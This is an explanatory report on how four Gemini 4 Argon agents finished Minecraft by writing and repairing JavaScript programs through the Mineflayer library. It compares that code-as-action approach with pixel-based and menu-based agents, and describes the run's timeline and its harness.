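# How Gemini 4 Argon agents finished Minecraft by writing and repairing 2,783 programs

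## The game, the agents and the run in brief

Minecraft is a video game in which players dig, build and fight in a world of cubic blocks. It sets no compulsory goal, but players can finish it by killing the Ender Dragon, the final boss, after which the closing credits roll. In October 2026, three researchers at Google DeepMind reported that four AI agents had finished the game by writing computer programs. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes a single run, the first the researchers launched. To their knowledge, it was the first time AI agents had completed the game on their own from start to finish. The run took 27 hours and 14 minutes, and the agents wrote 2,783 programs.

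Each agent played by writing a short program, reading the text that came back and writing another, without ever looking at a screen or pressing a key. Programmers work the same way, and the run tests how far this method can take a general-purpose model through one task that lasts more than a day. Minecraft suits this test because reaching the dragon takes so many steps.

### The route to the dragon

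A new player arrives empty-handed in the Overworld, a landscape of forests, caves and villages. Pickaxes come in grades, and each grade gives access to the material for a better one. The player can break a tree by hand and use the wood to make a pickaxe that mines stone. A stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, which a wooden one would destroy without yielding anything. The iron, once smelted in a furnace, makes a pickaxe that can mine diamonds.

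Players also use iron to make a bucket and a lighter called flint and steel. The bucket carries water or lava, and where the two meet they can form obsidian, a very hard black block. Flint and steel is made from iron and a piece of flint. The player builds an upright frame of obsidian and lights the inside to open a Nether portal, which leads to the second of the game's three worlds.

The Nether is a cavernous place full of fire and lava. Players go there to find a Nether fortress, where blazes live. Blazes are flying monsters that shoot fireballs, and players kill them for blaze rods, which can be made into blaze powder. Players also kill Endermen, tall, dark creatures that can teleport, for ender pearls. One blaze powder and one ender pearl make an Eye of Ender.

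When a player throws an eye into the air, it flies toward the nearest stronghold, an underground structure in the Overworld. Inside the stronghold is a frame with twelve sockets. Once every socket holds an eye, the frame becomes a portal to the End, a third world where the dragon lives on an island above a bottomless void. Ten crystals on top of obsidian pillars heal the dragon.

Faldor and colleagues divide this route into thirteen dependent steps. Expert players can bypass some of them, and the fastest can kill the dragon with crystals still standing. Most players, however, have to follow the order almost exactly, because making an eye requires blaze powder from the Nether, and the last portal opens only with a full set of eyes. A single eye can show the way to the stronghold, but in this run the team had to carry twelve there without losing them.

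The run took place in survival mode, the ordinary form of the game, where players find their own materials and can die by burning, drowning or falling. A player has 20 points of health. When these run out, the player returns to life at their bed, or at the world's starting point if they have no bed. Everything they were carrying stays on the ground where they died and normally vanishes after five minutes. Dying therefore matters little to a player carrying almost nothing, but it can set back a player carrying blaze powder by hours.

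The researchers ran Minecraft Java Edition 1.20.4 in a random world that nobody had scouted. They turned off cheat commands and set the difficulty to Easy, where monsters still attack but do less damage than on Normal or Hard, and hunger cannot kill. They could watch on a live dashboard and stop the run at any moment, but gave no input while it lasted. Their one-paragraph objective was for the team to defeat the dragon by any means within the rules of survival mode, with the players deciding how to share the work.

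### Gemini 4 Argon and the four players

Gemini 4 Argon is a language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to write text of its own, including program code. Google announced it on its blog on 30 September 2026 as a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, for coding, office work in large companies and defence against cyberattacks (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google released it to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, in a second post titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Paying subscribers to the company's chatbot got it the same day (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app*, 2026). On the technology site Android Authority, Oberoi told readers to expect better prose and fewer clichés from it (*Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*, 2026).

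Gemini 4 Argon is a general-purpose commercial product that Google did not build for Minecraft. Faldor and colleagues state that its training data gave it extensive knowledge of both the game and the software that connected it to the game. The run tests whether a general model can keep turning such knowledge into working programs for hours, not whether it can learn an unknown game from nothing.

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an *agent* when it runs in a loop of acting, reading the result and acting again. In this run, the agents acted only by writing code, a design known as *code as action*. The usual alternatives are to have the model pick from a fixed list of commands or press keys as a human player would.

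The code connected to the game through *Mineflayer*, a free, open-source library of ready-made JavaScript code. With Mineflayer, a program can read a player's position, health, inventory and surroundings, and can order basic actions such as walking to a point, digging out a block, crafting an item or attacking. The library contains no strategy, such as getting iron before diamonds, and no information about the crystals that heal the dragon. An agent short of iron would have to write a few lines that walked its player to a promising place and mined whatever ore was nearby.

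Each piece of JavaScript that an agent sends to its player counts as one *program*. The figure of 2,783 includes every program run up to the dragon's death, but not the 56 that the players ran in the day or so that the session continued afterwards.

The four agents ran on the same model with the same general instructions. Each agent had its own cloud machine and controlled one player. This report refers to the agents by their players' names: janesick, gyldenia, auratian and bulicame.

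| Player | Programs | Chat messages | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| janesick | 646 | 50 | Smelted iron and made tools; found the Nether fortress; calculated where the stronghold lay |
| gyldenia | 727 | 79 | Gathered food and supplies; later destroyed six of the ten crystals |
| auratian | 735 | 53 | Prepared and lit the Nether portal; worked out how to reach the crystals |
| bulicame | 675 | 47 | Went down for diamonds; helped build shelters for hunting Endermen; struck the final blow |
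| Team | 2,783 | 229 | |

The agents chose these roles themselves. Ten minutes into the run, janesick proposed a division of labour in the game's chat. Within a minute auratian answered with a different plan, gyldenia replied "Copy that!", and the jobs settled quickly after that. The division was never strict. The Nether portal was auratian's job, and auratian found 55 blocks of lava in a village, but gyldenia fetched flint and buckets for the portal, and janesick placed the last block of obsidian two seconds before auratian lit the frame.

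The agents split the programming almost evenly, each writing between 23 and 26 percent of the programs. The chat was less even, with gyldenia sending about a third of all messages.

A fifth agent, the *Observer*, also ran on Gemini 4 Argon but never played. Its job was to check the players' claims against the game's records and publish a running report.

### Thirteen steps in 27 hours

Times are measured from the first program. For each step, Faldor and colleagues record when the first team member reached it. The gaps in the right-hand column are the differences between these times.

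| Step | Time into the run | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Stone tools | 0h06 | 0h06 |
| Iron tools | 0h14 | 0h08 |
| Bucket | 0h14 | under a minute |
| Flint and steel | 1h04 | 0h50 |
| Nether portal | 1h42 | 0h38 |
| Nether fortress | 2h57 | 1h15 |
| Ender pearls | 3h06 | 0h09 |
| Blaze rods | 4h17 | 1h11 |
| Eyes of Ender | 10h43 | 6h26 |
| Stronghold | 13h17 | 2h34 |
| The End | 13h33 | 0h16 |
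| Ten crystals destroyed | 26h34 | 13h01 |
| Ender Dragon defeated | 27h14 | 0h40 |

The team completed eight of the thirteen steps in the first four and a quarter hours, but the opening was harder than that suggests, because getting a first ender pearl or blaze rod did not give the team the supply it needed. The team got its first ender pearl at 3h06 but didn't have 15 in a shared chest until about five and a half hours into the run. Blaze powder took even longer. After getting the first blaze rod, the agents needed more than six hours to bring powder safely back to the Overworld. At one point janesick burned to death while carrying twelve blaze powder, and at another a fireball from a Ghast, a floating monster in the Nether, destroyed a pile of dropped items.

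The time given for the stronghold, 13h17, is when bulicame reported that all twelve eyes were in place and the portal was lit. The team had known roughly where the stronghold was since 10h46, when janesick finished calculating its position, and spent most of the time in between getting the eyes there.

Progress then slowed sharply. The agents took 13 hours and 41 minutes, half of the whole run, to get from their first arrival in the End to the dragon's death, which accounted for only two of the thirteen steps. The times in the table don't reliably measure how difficult the programming was, because a long gap can come from deaths, long walks or a poor plan as easily as from faulty code. The plan caused much of the delay in the End, where the team took until about the twenty-first hour to deal with the crystals.

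The total of 27 hours and 14 minutes includes six restarts of the game server, which together stopped play for about 20 minutes. The server saved the world every five minutes and returned to the latest save after a failure, so a restart could also undo a little work. About 81 in-game days passed during the run, each lasting 20 minutes.

The team exchanged 229 chat messages, about one every seven minutes, and ran roughly twelve programs for each message. The agents also communicated through written notes that all of them could read. The players died 605 times before the win, mostly to monsters. Each player averaged one death every eleven minutes, even on a setting that reduces the damage monsters do.

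Faldor and colleagues cite a median of 45 hours for human players to finish the game's main story, from HowLongToBeat, a website that collects completion times. The record for speedrunners, who play to finish as fast as possible, is under seven minutes in a random world. Neither figure is directly comparable, because the agents played as a team of four on Easy and received their surroundings as exact data. The team's time comes to about 109 player-hours. For around 60 percent of that time, a player had no program running while its agent read results, reasoned and wrote the next program.

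## Choosing code over keystrokes or ready-made commands

Besides writing code, a model can act in a game in two main ways. It can watch the screen and use a keyboard and mouse, or it can pick from a fixed list of commands that people wrote beforehand, such as "collect wood" or "craft a pickaxe".

Suppose a player with a stone pickaxe needs eight pieces of iron ore, and the nearest is 16 blocks away. Minecraft updates its world 20 times a second, and a keyboard-and-mouse model may have to choose an action at each update. Walking to the ore takes a little under four seconds, or about 75 choices. Breaking one block takes about 23 more, and nearly all of those are to keep holding the mouse button down.

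A menu of ready-made commands might include one that collects eight pieces of ore. If it only has commands for finding, walking and digging, the model needs about two dozen commands and has to read a result after each one. With code, the model can write a loop that finds the nearest ore, walks there, digs and repeats until the player has eight pieces. It can also make the player retreat when its health drops below ten.

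Faldor and colleagues report that the median program in the Gemini run lasted 33.5 seconds. A model choosing 20 actions a second would make 670 choices in that time. The four agents called the model roughly 24,000 times, or about nine times per program, because they also had to manage notes and files.

### Keyboard and mouse

A model that plays from the screen needs no library such as Mineflayer and gets no information that a human player lacks. In principle it can play any game that people can. But even a modest goal takes thousands of tiny actions, and the game rarely shows whether a particular one helped.

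Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Video PreTraining* (2022), used recordings of human players to get around this. They gathered about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the internet and kept roughly 70,000 hours of clean footage. A video doesn't record which keys the player pressed, so the researchers paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software logged their input. They used these logs to train a model to infer the keys from the video, then used that model to label the internet footage. A second model, VPT, learned to imitate the labelled play. The researchers then improved VPT with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. After this training, VPT made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent of ten-minute games.

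DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, found diamonds without any human recordings. It learned a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will follow each action, and practised on those predictions. According to Scientific American, the team rewarded it for intermediate steps toward a diamond and reset the game every 30 minutes so that it would learn general rules rather than one particular world. It needed about nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond, which takes an expert human 20 to 30 minutes. Its controls also made the task somewhat easier, because it could craft an item with a single action, while a human has to click through a menu.

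Dreamer 4 did not have that help. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained it only on existing recordings, so it never practised in the real game. It still found diamonds with mouse and keyboard, working from raw pixels and taking more than 20,000 actions. It clearly outperformed VPT's imitation-trained agent with a hundredth of the data, but in the paper's tests it found diamonds in only 0.7 percent of hour-long games.

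More recent systems aim for breadth. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind's SIMA Team described in 2025, uses a Gemini model to follow instructions in many 3D games with keyboard and mouse. The team tested it on separate Minecraft tasks that it had not trained on, rather than on the full route to the dragon. Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) describes a model that learned from internet video and can pursue Minecraft goals it has not seen before. The company is mainly interested in robots that can work on their own for hours. Robots rarely come with a library that lists every object around them, so play from pixels is worth working on even where code gets further.

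In Minecraft, code has got much further. VPT and the Dreamer systems stopped at diamonds or diamond tools, while the Gemini team had diamonds within two hours. Jeff Clune, one of VPT's developers, told Scientific American that killing the Ender Dragon was an even bigger target for AI. But the Gemini agents also had an advantage unrelated to how they acted, because Mineflayer gave them the exact position of every nearby block and creature, including ore behind solid rock. A pixel-based model has to recognise a block before it can dig it. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that playing from pixels remains much harder.

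Reaction speed can favour keyboard and mouse control. A small, specialised network can choose an action many times a second, but a large language model that reasons before it acts may need several seconds for one choice, long enough for a monster to kill the player. One remedy is to pause the game while the model reasons. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished the puzzle game Portal in 24 hours for $571 in model use. Daily News' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Autonomously Beats 3D Puzzle Game Portal* reports that the set-up froze the game while Astra analysed screenshots and coordinates, and unfroze it only to carry out a planned sequence of actions. This suits a single-player game, but on a server that four players share, each pause would interrupt the other three.

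### A fixed menu of commands

When a model chooses from a menu of ready-made commands, people have already solved the hard parts. The model writes a command's name and a few details, usually in JSON, a text format for structured data, and ordinary software carries out the command. *Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham and colleagues, 2025) introduced Mindcraft, a platform on which language models control Minecraft characters. One of its commands collects a given number of blocks of a given kind, and the developers' code handles the walking and digging.

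Ready-made commands make the model's job much easier. The developers can test each one before the game starts, and although the model can still pick the wrong command or fill in the wrong details, it can't misspell a function or write an endless loop. A fixed list of commands is also safer because the model can't do anything else. Mindcraft can let its models write code too, but its developers leave that option off by default and warn users that a malicious message could get a model to write code that attacks their computer.

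The drawback is that each command normally requires its own call to the model. The model has to read one result before it can choose the next command, so a job with 30 small steps takes 30 rounds of waiting. Unless a command has its own loop or condition, the model has to repeat steps and check results itself. It also has to do any arithmetic in its own text, where it can make mistakes, unless someone has supplied a calculator.

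Most importantly, a menu covers only what its designers thought of. In the End, the Gemini agents eventually reached the healing crystals by stacking dirt beside each pillar, punching the crystal and digging back down. A menu with commands for placing, digging and hitting would have allowed this, though slowly, while one with only "attack the nearest monster" would have made it impossible.

Designers can add larger commands to reduce the number of calls, but then the designers are doing more of the playing. A command called "find a Nether fortress" would save the model a long search, but its name would also give away that fortresses matter. The more commands like this a menu contains, the harder it is to judge how much of a success is due to the model.

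### Code that the model writes itself

Robotics researchers used this approach before the Minecraft agents did. In *Code as Policies* (2023), Liang and colleagues had a language model turn instructions in ordinary language into short Python programs for robots. They showed it a few instructions paired with code and gave it functions for locating objects and moving the arm. If told to move a block slightly to the left, the model could write a program that read the block's position, subtracted a few centimetres and sent the arm to the result. When a program called a function that didn't exist yet, the system asked the model to write that function too.

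A menu of "locate" and "move" commands would give a robot the same basic abilities, but code can combine them using loops, conditions and exact arithmetic before the model has to make another decision. Liang and colleagues also found that a program cannot respond to anything the perception functions fail to report, or make a movement the control functions don't offer.

Wang, Chen and colleagues compared the formats directly in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024), which introduced the CodeAct method. They had 17 language models call the same tools from Python code, through JSON or through a fixed text format. On 82 tasks that needed several tools, the best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4 percent with code, 52.4 percent with JSON and 53.7 percent with text. It also needed fewer rounds with code, averaging 5.5 compared with 7.6 for JSON.

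The advantage disappeared when a task needed only one call. On a separate test of such tasks, the same GPT-4 model was right 82.7 percent of the time with JSON and 76.7 percent with code. A loop or a stored value doesn't help when there is nothing to repeat or store, and writing a program adds chances for error. Minecraft has both kinds of task. Eating bread needs one command, while gathering 64 blocks of stone needs dozens of steps with checks in between.

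Voyager brought the method to Minecraft. Wang, Xie and colleagues presented it in *Voyager* (2023), and like the Gemini agents it wrote JavaScript programs for Mineflayer. The language model behind it was GPT-4, as NVIDIA's *A Mine-Blowing Breakthrough* notes. Voyager worked in a cycle:

1. An automatic curriculum asked GPT-4 for a suitable next task, given the player's inventory, its surroundings and what it had already done. The overall aim was to discover as many different things as possible.
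2. GPT-4 wrote a program for the task. It could use earlier programs and a set of basic functions that the researchers had written, for instance for mining, crafting and smelting.
3. The program ran in the game, and GPT-4 received any error messages along with the result.
4. A separate call to GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete. If it wasn't, GPT-4 revised the program, for up to four rounds in all, before Voyager moved on to a different task.
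5. A successful program went into a *skill library* with a short description, so that Voyager could find it again when a similar task came up.

After 160 rounds of this, Voyager had obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the best earlier method tested. It made wooden tools up to 15.3 times faster than the other methods, and it was the only one to make diamond tools, which it did in one of three attempts.

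The researchers also removed parts of Voyager to see what each contributed. Replacing the curriculum with random tasks reduced the number of items by 93 percent, and removing the check for success reduced it by 73 percent. These tests show how much Voyager depended on the curriculum and the check, but they don't compare code with any other form of action.

Unlike Voyager, the Gemini agents started without a curriculum, a mechanism for storing skills or extra functions for mining and crafting, though their instructions did tell them to build reusable tools and verify results. Their game was also harsher, because Voyager's player kept its inventory when it died and so could never lose hours of work that way. The Gemini team also had one distant goal from the start, whereas Voyager could choose whatever task suited its situation.

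A running program can react at the speed of the game, even though writing code doesn't make the language model think any faster. One of the Gemini programs read a moving object's position every 50 milliseconds. But a program can only respond in ways the model planned for. If a Ghast starts shooting and the code doesn't handle Ghasts, the player keeps mining until the program finishes or times out. Between programs, the player has no protection unless the agent left code running in the background.

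Code can also go wrong in more ways than a command can. A program may crash halfway through and leave the player somewhere dangerous. It may also finish normally without doing its job, which is harder to notice. Because the model can write anything, someone has to restrict what the code can access. In the Gemini run, the programs could control only the agent's own player and could not write files or start other software.

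### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Companies that sell or maintain the technology ran most of the later tests of code against direct tool calls, and they mostly used office and research tasks rather than games. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) compared ordinary tool calls with a feature that lets Claude models call tools from Python. On complex research tasks, code cut the average number of tokens (word fragments) the model processed by 37 percent, from 43,588 to 27,297. Most of the saving came from letting the program filter or add up results without showing them to the model. Accuracy improved less, from 25.6 to 28.5 percent on one test of finding internal information. Anthropic advises against using the feature for simple tasks that need only one call, which fits the CodeAct results.

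In a game that lasts more than a day, keeping the model's working text short may matter more than the small gain in accuracy. A program can search thousands of blocks for iron and report one position. If all those blocks went into the working text, they would crowd out the model's plan.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and maintains a library for agents that write code, documented a weakness of such agents in *CodeAgents + Structure* (2025). In 2.4 percent of 15,724 recorded attempts at tasks, the agent's first reply was so badly formatted that the software could not extract the code. These attempts succeeded 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 51.3 percent for the rest, though some of that difference may reflect harder tasks or weaker models. Hugging Face got better results from capable models by having them put their code inside a JSON structure, but smaller models struggled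 to handle both formats at once.

In 2026 the largest reported differences in score came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 66 percent with the benchmark's standard harness, the software that connects a model to its task, and 99.9 percent with a richer one. The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, reported a wider gap for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16 percent with the standard harness and 99.95 percent with theirs. Their harness let the model run shell commands, search text and work with files, and it completed every level without screenshots.

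The software around Opus 5 therefore changed its score by about 70 points, while the gap between Astra and Opus 5 on the standard set-up was about 36. This is a strong reason not to judge a model by its score alone. It is weaker evidence for code as action, because the richer set-ups changed several things at once, including how the agent's loop worked and what it could store. The games also accept only a few moves, so an agent could use code to analyse a level and plan ahead, but it still had to choose from those moves.

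### Two earlier dragon kills

Until 2026, most long Minecraft experiments with language models ended at diamond tools, and many researchers treated a diamond as the ultimate challenge. Fan and colleagues had called killing the dragon after starting empty-handed a moonshot in *MineDojo* (2022), which introduced a large set of Minecraft tasks for AI. Two community projects reported dragon kills shortly before the Gemini paper appeared, and Faldor and colleagues cite and describe both in one sentence.

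For the project Mine AI MCP, the developer AI Bengineering connected a single Claude Opus 5 agent to the game through 37 high-level tools. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools. The agent's successful run is dated 15 September 2026 and was on Normal difficulty, one step above the Easy setting the Gemini team used.

Malde's project, which went online on 20 September, used one model to plan and another to select actions. Its title, *Astra and JEV Minecraft agent*, suggests that one of them was GPT-6 Astra. It ran on Peaceful difficulty with a fixed seed, the number from which Minecraft generates a world. Anyone who enters the same seed gets the same landscape, and speedrunners share seeds that make the game quick to finish.

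| | Gemini run | AI Bengineering | Malde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Four Gemini 4 Argon agents | One Claude Opus 5 agent | A planner and an action-selection model |
| Action format | JavaScript programs that the agents wrote | Calls to 37 high-level tools | Actions that the second model selected |
| Difficulty | Easy | Normal | Peaceful |
| World | Random, not scouted | Not given by Faldor and colleagues | Fixed speedrun seed |
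| Human-written help | Mineflayer and its pathfinding plugin | The 37 tools | A world chosen in advance |

On Peaceful difficulty, Blazes and Endermen don't appear, so a player can't collect blaze rods and make Eyes of Ender in the usual way. Each of the twelve sockets in a stronghold's portal has a one-in-ten chance of starting with an eye, so all twelve are full in about one portal in a trillion. A fixed seed can solve that problem, because players know of worlds where the portal is already complete. If Malde used one of these, the run skipped the part of the route that took the Gemini team most of its first ten hours.

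The Claude run is a more serious comparison because it shows that a model can kill the dragon without writing its own programs, with one player and on a harder setting than the Gemini team faced. Code as action was therefore not necessary to win, but it shifted more of the programming from people to the agents. AI Bengineering's agent received 37 tools made for Minecraft, while the Gemini agents started with a general library and had to write everything beyond it. They still relied on human work for one of the hardest problems in the game, getting around obstacles, which Mineflayer's pathfinding plugin handled.

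Neither project can show whether code works better than a menu, because they used different models and different numbers of players. By the autumn of 2026, a frontier model might have succeeded with either format. Four players can gather more and rescue each other's belongings, but they also have to coordinate. White and colleagues found that agents' performance dropped by as much as 15 percent when they had to communicate detailed plans. It is therefore unclear whether having a team helped or hurt.

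Luck can also decide a single run. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that GPT-6 Astra got further than any other system in a 141-hour Minecraft test by the evaluation company Vals AI. Astra had put its most valuable items in a chest. Then a creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed the chest and the bed where Astra's player would have returned to life, and Astra spent several hours growing potatoes. A better storage plan might have prevented this, but choosing between code and commands would not have kept the creeper away. The runs that become known are also a biased sample, because people publish dragon kills, and an abandoned attempt with either format is much less likely to be cited.

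A fair test of code against ready-made commands would keep the model, the set of random worlds, the difficulty, the number of players and the text describing the surroundings the same. In some runs the model would choose from a menu of tools, and in others it would call those same tools from its own code. Each group would need many runs, because one explosion can undo a day's work. CodeAct made this kind of comparison on tasks that took a few rounds. For a task that takes more than a day, the evidence so far is a few successes under different conditions.

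## Connecting the model to the game through code

Each agent in the Gemini run sent its programs to the game through a *command-line client*, a small tool that runs when someone types a command into a terminal. The client sent the code to the agent's *bot*, the software that Mineflayer uses to control a player. A bot logs in to a Minecraft server much as a person's copy of the game does. The code ran in the bot, and the client returned the text that the code printed.

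### One cycle

Suppose an agent needs a piece of iron ore. It could send the following program, which is an illustration and not one of the run's 2,783:

```javascript
const { GoalGetToBlock } = require('mineflayer-pathfinder').goals

const ore = bot.findBlock({
  matching: block => block.name === 'iron_ore',
  maxDistance: 32
})
if (!ore) {
  console.log('No iron ore within 32 blocks')
  return
}

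const { x, y, z } = ore.position
await bot.pathfinder.goto(new GoalGetToBlock(x, y, z))
await bot.equip(bot.pathfinder.bestHarvestTool(ore), 'hand')
await bot.dig(ore)

console.log('Position:', bot.entity.position, 'Health:', bot.health)
console.log(bot.inventory.items().map(item => item.count + ' ' + item.name))
```

The program looks for the nearest iron ore within 32 blocks. If there is none, it prints a message and stops. Otherwise the player walks to a spot next to the ore, takes out the best tool it has and breaks the block. The last two lines print the player's position, health and inventory.

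The agent sees only this text, or an error message if the code failed, so it has to decide in advance what it will need to know. The inventory line is needed because the digging function finishes when the block breaks, but the ore stays on the ground until the player gets close enough to pick it up. If the program only printed "Got the iron" at the end, the message would appear whether or not the player had it.

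A program ran until it finished or reached a time limit, which was 60 seconds unless the agent set another. Without a limit, a program waiting for something that never happened could hold up its agent indefinitely. But some ordinary jobs take longer than a minute. A furnace takes ten seconds to smelt one piece of iron ore, so an agent smelting eight pieces had to either raise the limit or leave the furnace running and use a second program to collect the iron.

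### The rules for a program

Faldor and colleagues had the agents write each program as the body of an *asynchronous function* that receives the bot. A function is a block of code that takes input and does a job with it. An asynchronous function can pause while something else finishes, and the word "await" in the example marks each pause. Without "await" before the walking command, the program would try to dig while the player was still walking.

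The researchers loaded the pathfinding plugin in advance but added no *helper functions*, pieces of code that later programs can call without rewriting them.

The code ran in Node.js, software that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Programs could load Node.js *modules*, which are packages of ready-made code. Mineflayer uses one such module to do arithmetic with three-dimensional coordinates, which give the position of each block in Minecraft.

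The researchers blocked code from starting other software or writing files, both of which Node.js normally allows. The agents had ordinary software tools on their cloud machines for managing notes and files outside the game.

Most values that a program creates disappear when it ends. The exception is anything saved on the *global object*, a store that all code in the same running process can reach. An agent could save a chest's coordinates or a whole helper function there and use it in the next program. The global object exists only in the computer's working memory, so agents had to use files or shared memory for anything that needed to survive a software restart.

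### What Mineflayer does and what it leaves to the agent

Mineflayer's reference manual lists some functions that are close to pressing keys. The basic movement function switches seven controls on and off: forward, back, left, right, jump, sprint and sneak. Other functions carry out a complete small action.

| Action | What Mineflayer does | What the agent's code has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | Holds down the movement controls | The destination, with the route coming from the pathfinding plugin |
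| Dig | Turns the player toward a block and digs until it breaks | Which block and tool to use, and whether lava might lie behind it |
| Place | Puts the item in hand against one side of an existing block | Where to stand and in what order to build |
| Craft | Carries out one recipe a given number of times | How to get the ingredients, including any that need crafting first |
| Attack | Hits one creature once | Distance, weapon, timing and when to run away |

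Crafting, for example, leaves much of the work to the agent. A program can look up every recipe that makes a wooden pickaxe from what the player is carrying. If the player has only logs, the list comes back empty, because a pickaxe needs planks and sticks. The program has to turn logs into planks, some of the planks into sticks and some into a crafting table, then place the table and look up the recipes again. The crafting function's quantity setting can also mislead, because it counts how many times to use a recipe, not how many items to make. Each use of the stick recipe makes four sticks, so a program that needs eight has to set the quantity to two.

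Each new block must be placed against an existing one, so a program that builds a portal frame has to order its placements so that every piece of obsidian touches something solid. Mineflayer waits for the server to confirm each block, but doesn't check whether the blocks form a portal.

Mineflayer also reports *events*, such as a change in the player's health or a creature appearing nearby. A program can attach code to an event so that, for example, the player retreats as soon as it loses health. This code can keep running after the program ends, which is useful for defence but can interfere with the next program.

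People have already written code for many of these jobs. *Mineflayer*, an overview by PrismarineJS, the open-source group behind the library, lists separate plugins for fighting, eating, putting on armour, choosing tools, aiming bows and collecting blocks. The Gemini agents received none of these plugins. For a player to eat before it ran out of energy, its agent had to write code that checked the player's hunger, found food in the inventory and made the player eat it.

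Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes a more elaborate connection between models and Minecraft. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, and a company called Olam Labs built a harness on top of Mineflayer with its own tools for observing the world, remembering things and sending messages. Agents could still write scripts. In one experiment, 50 agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol spent three hours trying to build a civilisation. Killing the dragon wasn't their task, so the experiment can't show whether the extra tools would have helped the Gemini team. But the harness is an example of combining ready-made tools with code, and it shows that systems "built on Mineflayer" can give agents very different amounts of human help.

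### The pathfinding plugin

The ready-made tool that helped the Gemini agents most was *Mineflayer-pathfinder*, a plugin that moves a player from one place to another. Without it, the agents would have had to write their own code to walk forward, detect steps, jump at the right moment and avoid cliffs. Nearly every job in Minecraft involves walking somewhere, so a fault in that code would have broken a large share of the programs.

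The plugin uses A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard method for finding the cheapest route. It treats each place where a player could stand as a point, and gives a cost to every move between points, such as a step, a jump or a short drop. For each point n that it considers, it calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the best route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the cost from n to the goal. The plugin explores the point with the lowest total first. The straight-line distance to the goal is a typical estimate. As long as the estimate is never higher than the true cost, the search can't overlook a cheaper route by dismissing it too early.

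In Minecraft, the plugin can also plan routes that change the landscape, by digging through obstacles or placing blocks to cross gaps. It adds a penalty to a move for digging or placing blocks, so the player can end up walking around a small obstacle but tunneling through a large one. The player can also swim, jump across gaps and climb by stacking blocks underfoot, which is how the team later got up to the crystals in the End. If the terrain changes during the walk, the plugin plans a new route.

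The plugin's default settings help keep the player alive. The player won't drop more than four blocks unless it lands in water. It won't dig out a block that touches liquid, because that could release lava, or one beneath sand or gravel that could fall. A program can also specify types of creatures to avoid and areas where the player must not step, dig or build.

An agent only has to choose a goal, which can be an exact block, a spot beside a chest, a certain height or a moving creature to follow. The goal can also be a list of places, any of which will do, so one command can send a player to whichever nearby tree is easiest to reach.

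The A* pathfinding algorithm has been in textbooks for decades, and Gemini 4 Argon could probably have written a basic version. Getting the details specific to Minecraft right would have taken much longer, since each mistake might have shown up only when a player drowned or fell. The agents did write every program they ran, as Faldor and colleagues state, but thousands of those programs could be short because someone else had already written the code for walking.

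The plugin can't use ladders or vines, and its developers describe its gate-opening feature as unreliable and leave it switched off. By default, the plugin spends up to five seconds searching for a route, and it may find only part of one or none at all. The player can also get stuck or run out of blocks to build with. The agent then has to work out what went wrong and choose a closer goal, fetch more dirt or write the movement code itself.

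A player can reach its destination and still damage a building on the way, because digging is on by default and the plugin protects chests but not ordinary walls. Unless its program turns digging off, a player leaving a shelter may break through the side and make a hole that lets monsters in.

### What the agents could perceive

The agents' programs could find ore behind solid rock because they searched the data the server had sent about the surrounding blocks, not a picture of them. Mineflayer has separate functions for finding a block and checking whether the player can see it, so a program can search without checking visibility. The search covers 16 blocks in every direction by default, and a program can set a larger distance.

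Code makes mining much easier. A person looking for diamonds digs long tunnels and hopes to uncover some, whereas a program can get the coordinates of the nearest ore and dig straight to it. According to PrismarineJS, a search takes milliseconds.

However, the search only covers terrain that the server has sent, and Mineflayer returns an empty value for any point outside it. The agents could use the search to find ore in the next cave, but they still had to explore to find a fortress on the far side of the Nether.

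Programs could locate creatures in the same way, even behind a wall or behind the player. Some creatures also come with further data, and the fields differ by kind of creature, according to wiki.vg's *Entity metadata*, a reference on the data that Minecraft servers and players' computers exchange. An ordinary copy of the game uses this data to draw and animate creatures, but a program can read the values directly.

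The agents could read the Ender Dragon's internal state, including its behaviour phase. Minecraft Wiki's *Ender Dragon* describes several phases. The dragon normally circles. After a player destroys a crystal, it starts *strafing* and shoots a fireball once it is within 64 blocks of its target. When it dives, it heads for where the player was when the dive began. It also *perches* near the ground at the centre of the island, where players can reach it with a sword.

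A human player has to recognise these phases from the dragon's movements. A program can read the phase as a number, so it could move the player aside when a dive begins or delay an attack until the dragon perches. The agent still needs to know what each phase means and write code that responds before the phase ends.

In other ways the agents perceived less than a person would. Someone standing in a shelter can see at a glance that a corner is missing, but an agent has to think of that possibility and write a program to check the blocks in the walls and roof. Printing every block in the area would add too much to its working text, since even a cube 16 blocks wide contains 4,096 blocks.

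### What the instructions contained

The one-paragraph objective included no strategy for the game, such as looking for a fortress or destroying the crystals first.

The general instructions included advice to verify results, build reusable tools, test new tools on short tasks before relying on them, and record what the agents learned. This advice could apply to other programming work and didn't include game knowledge, such as how to make an Eye of Ender.

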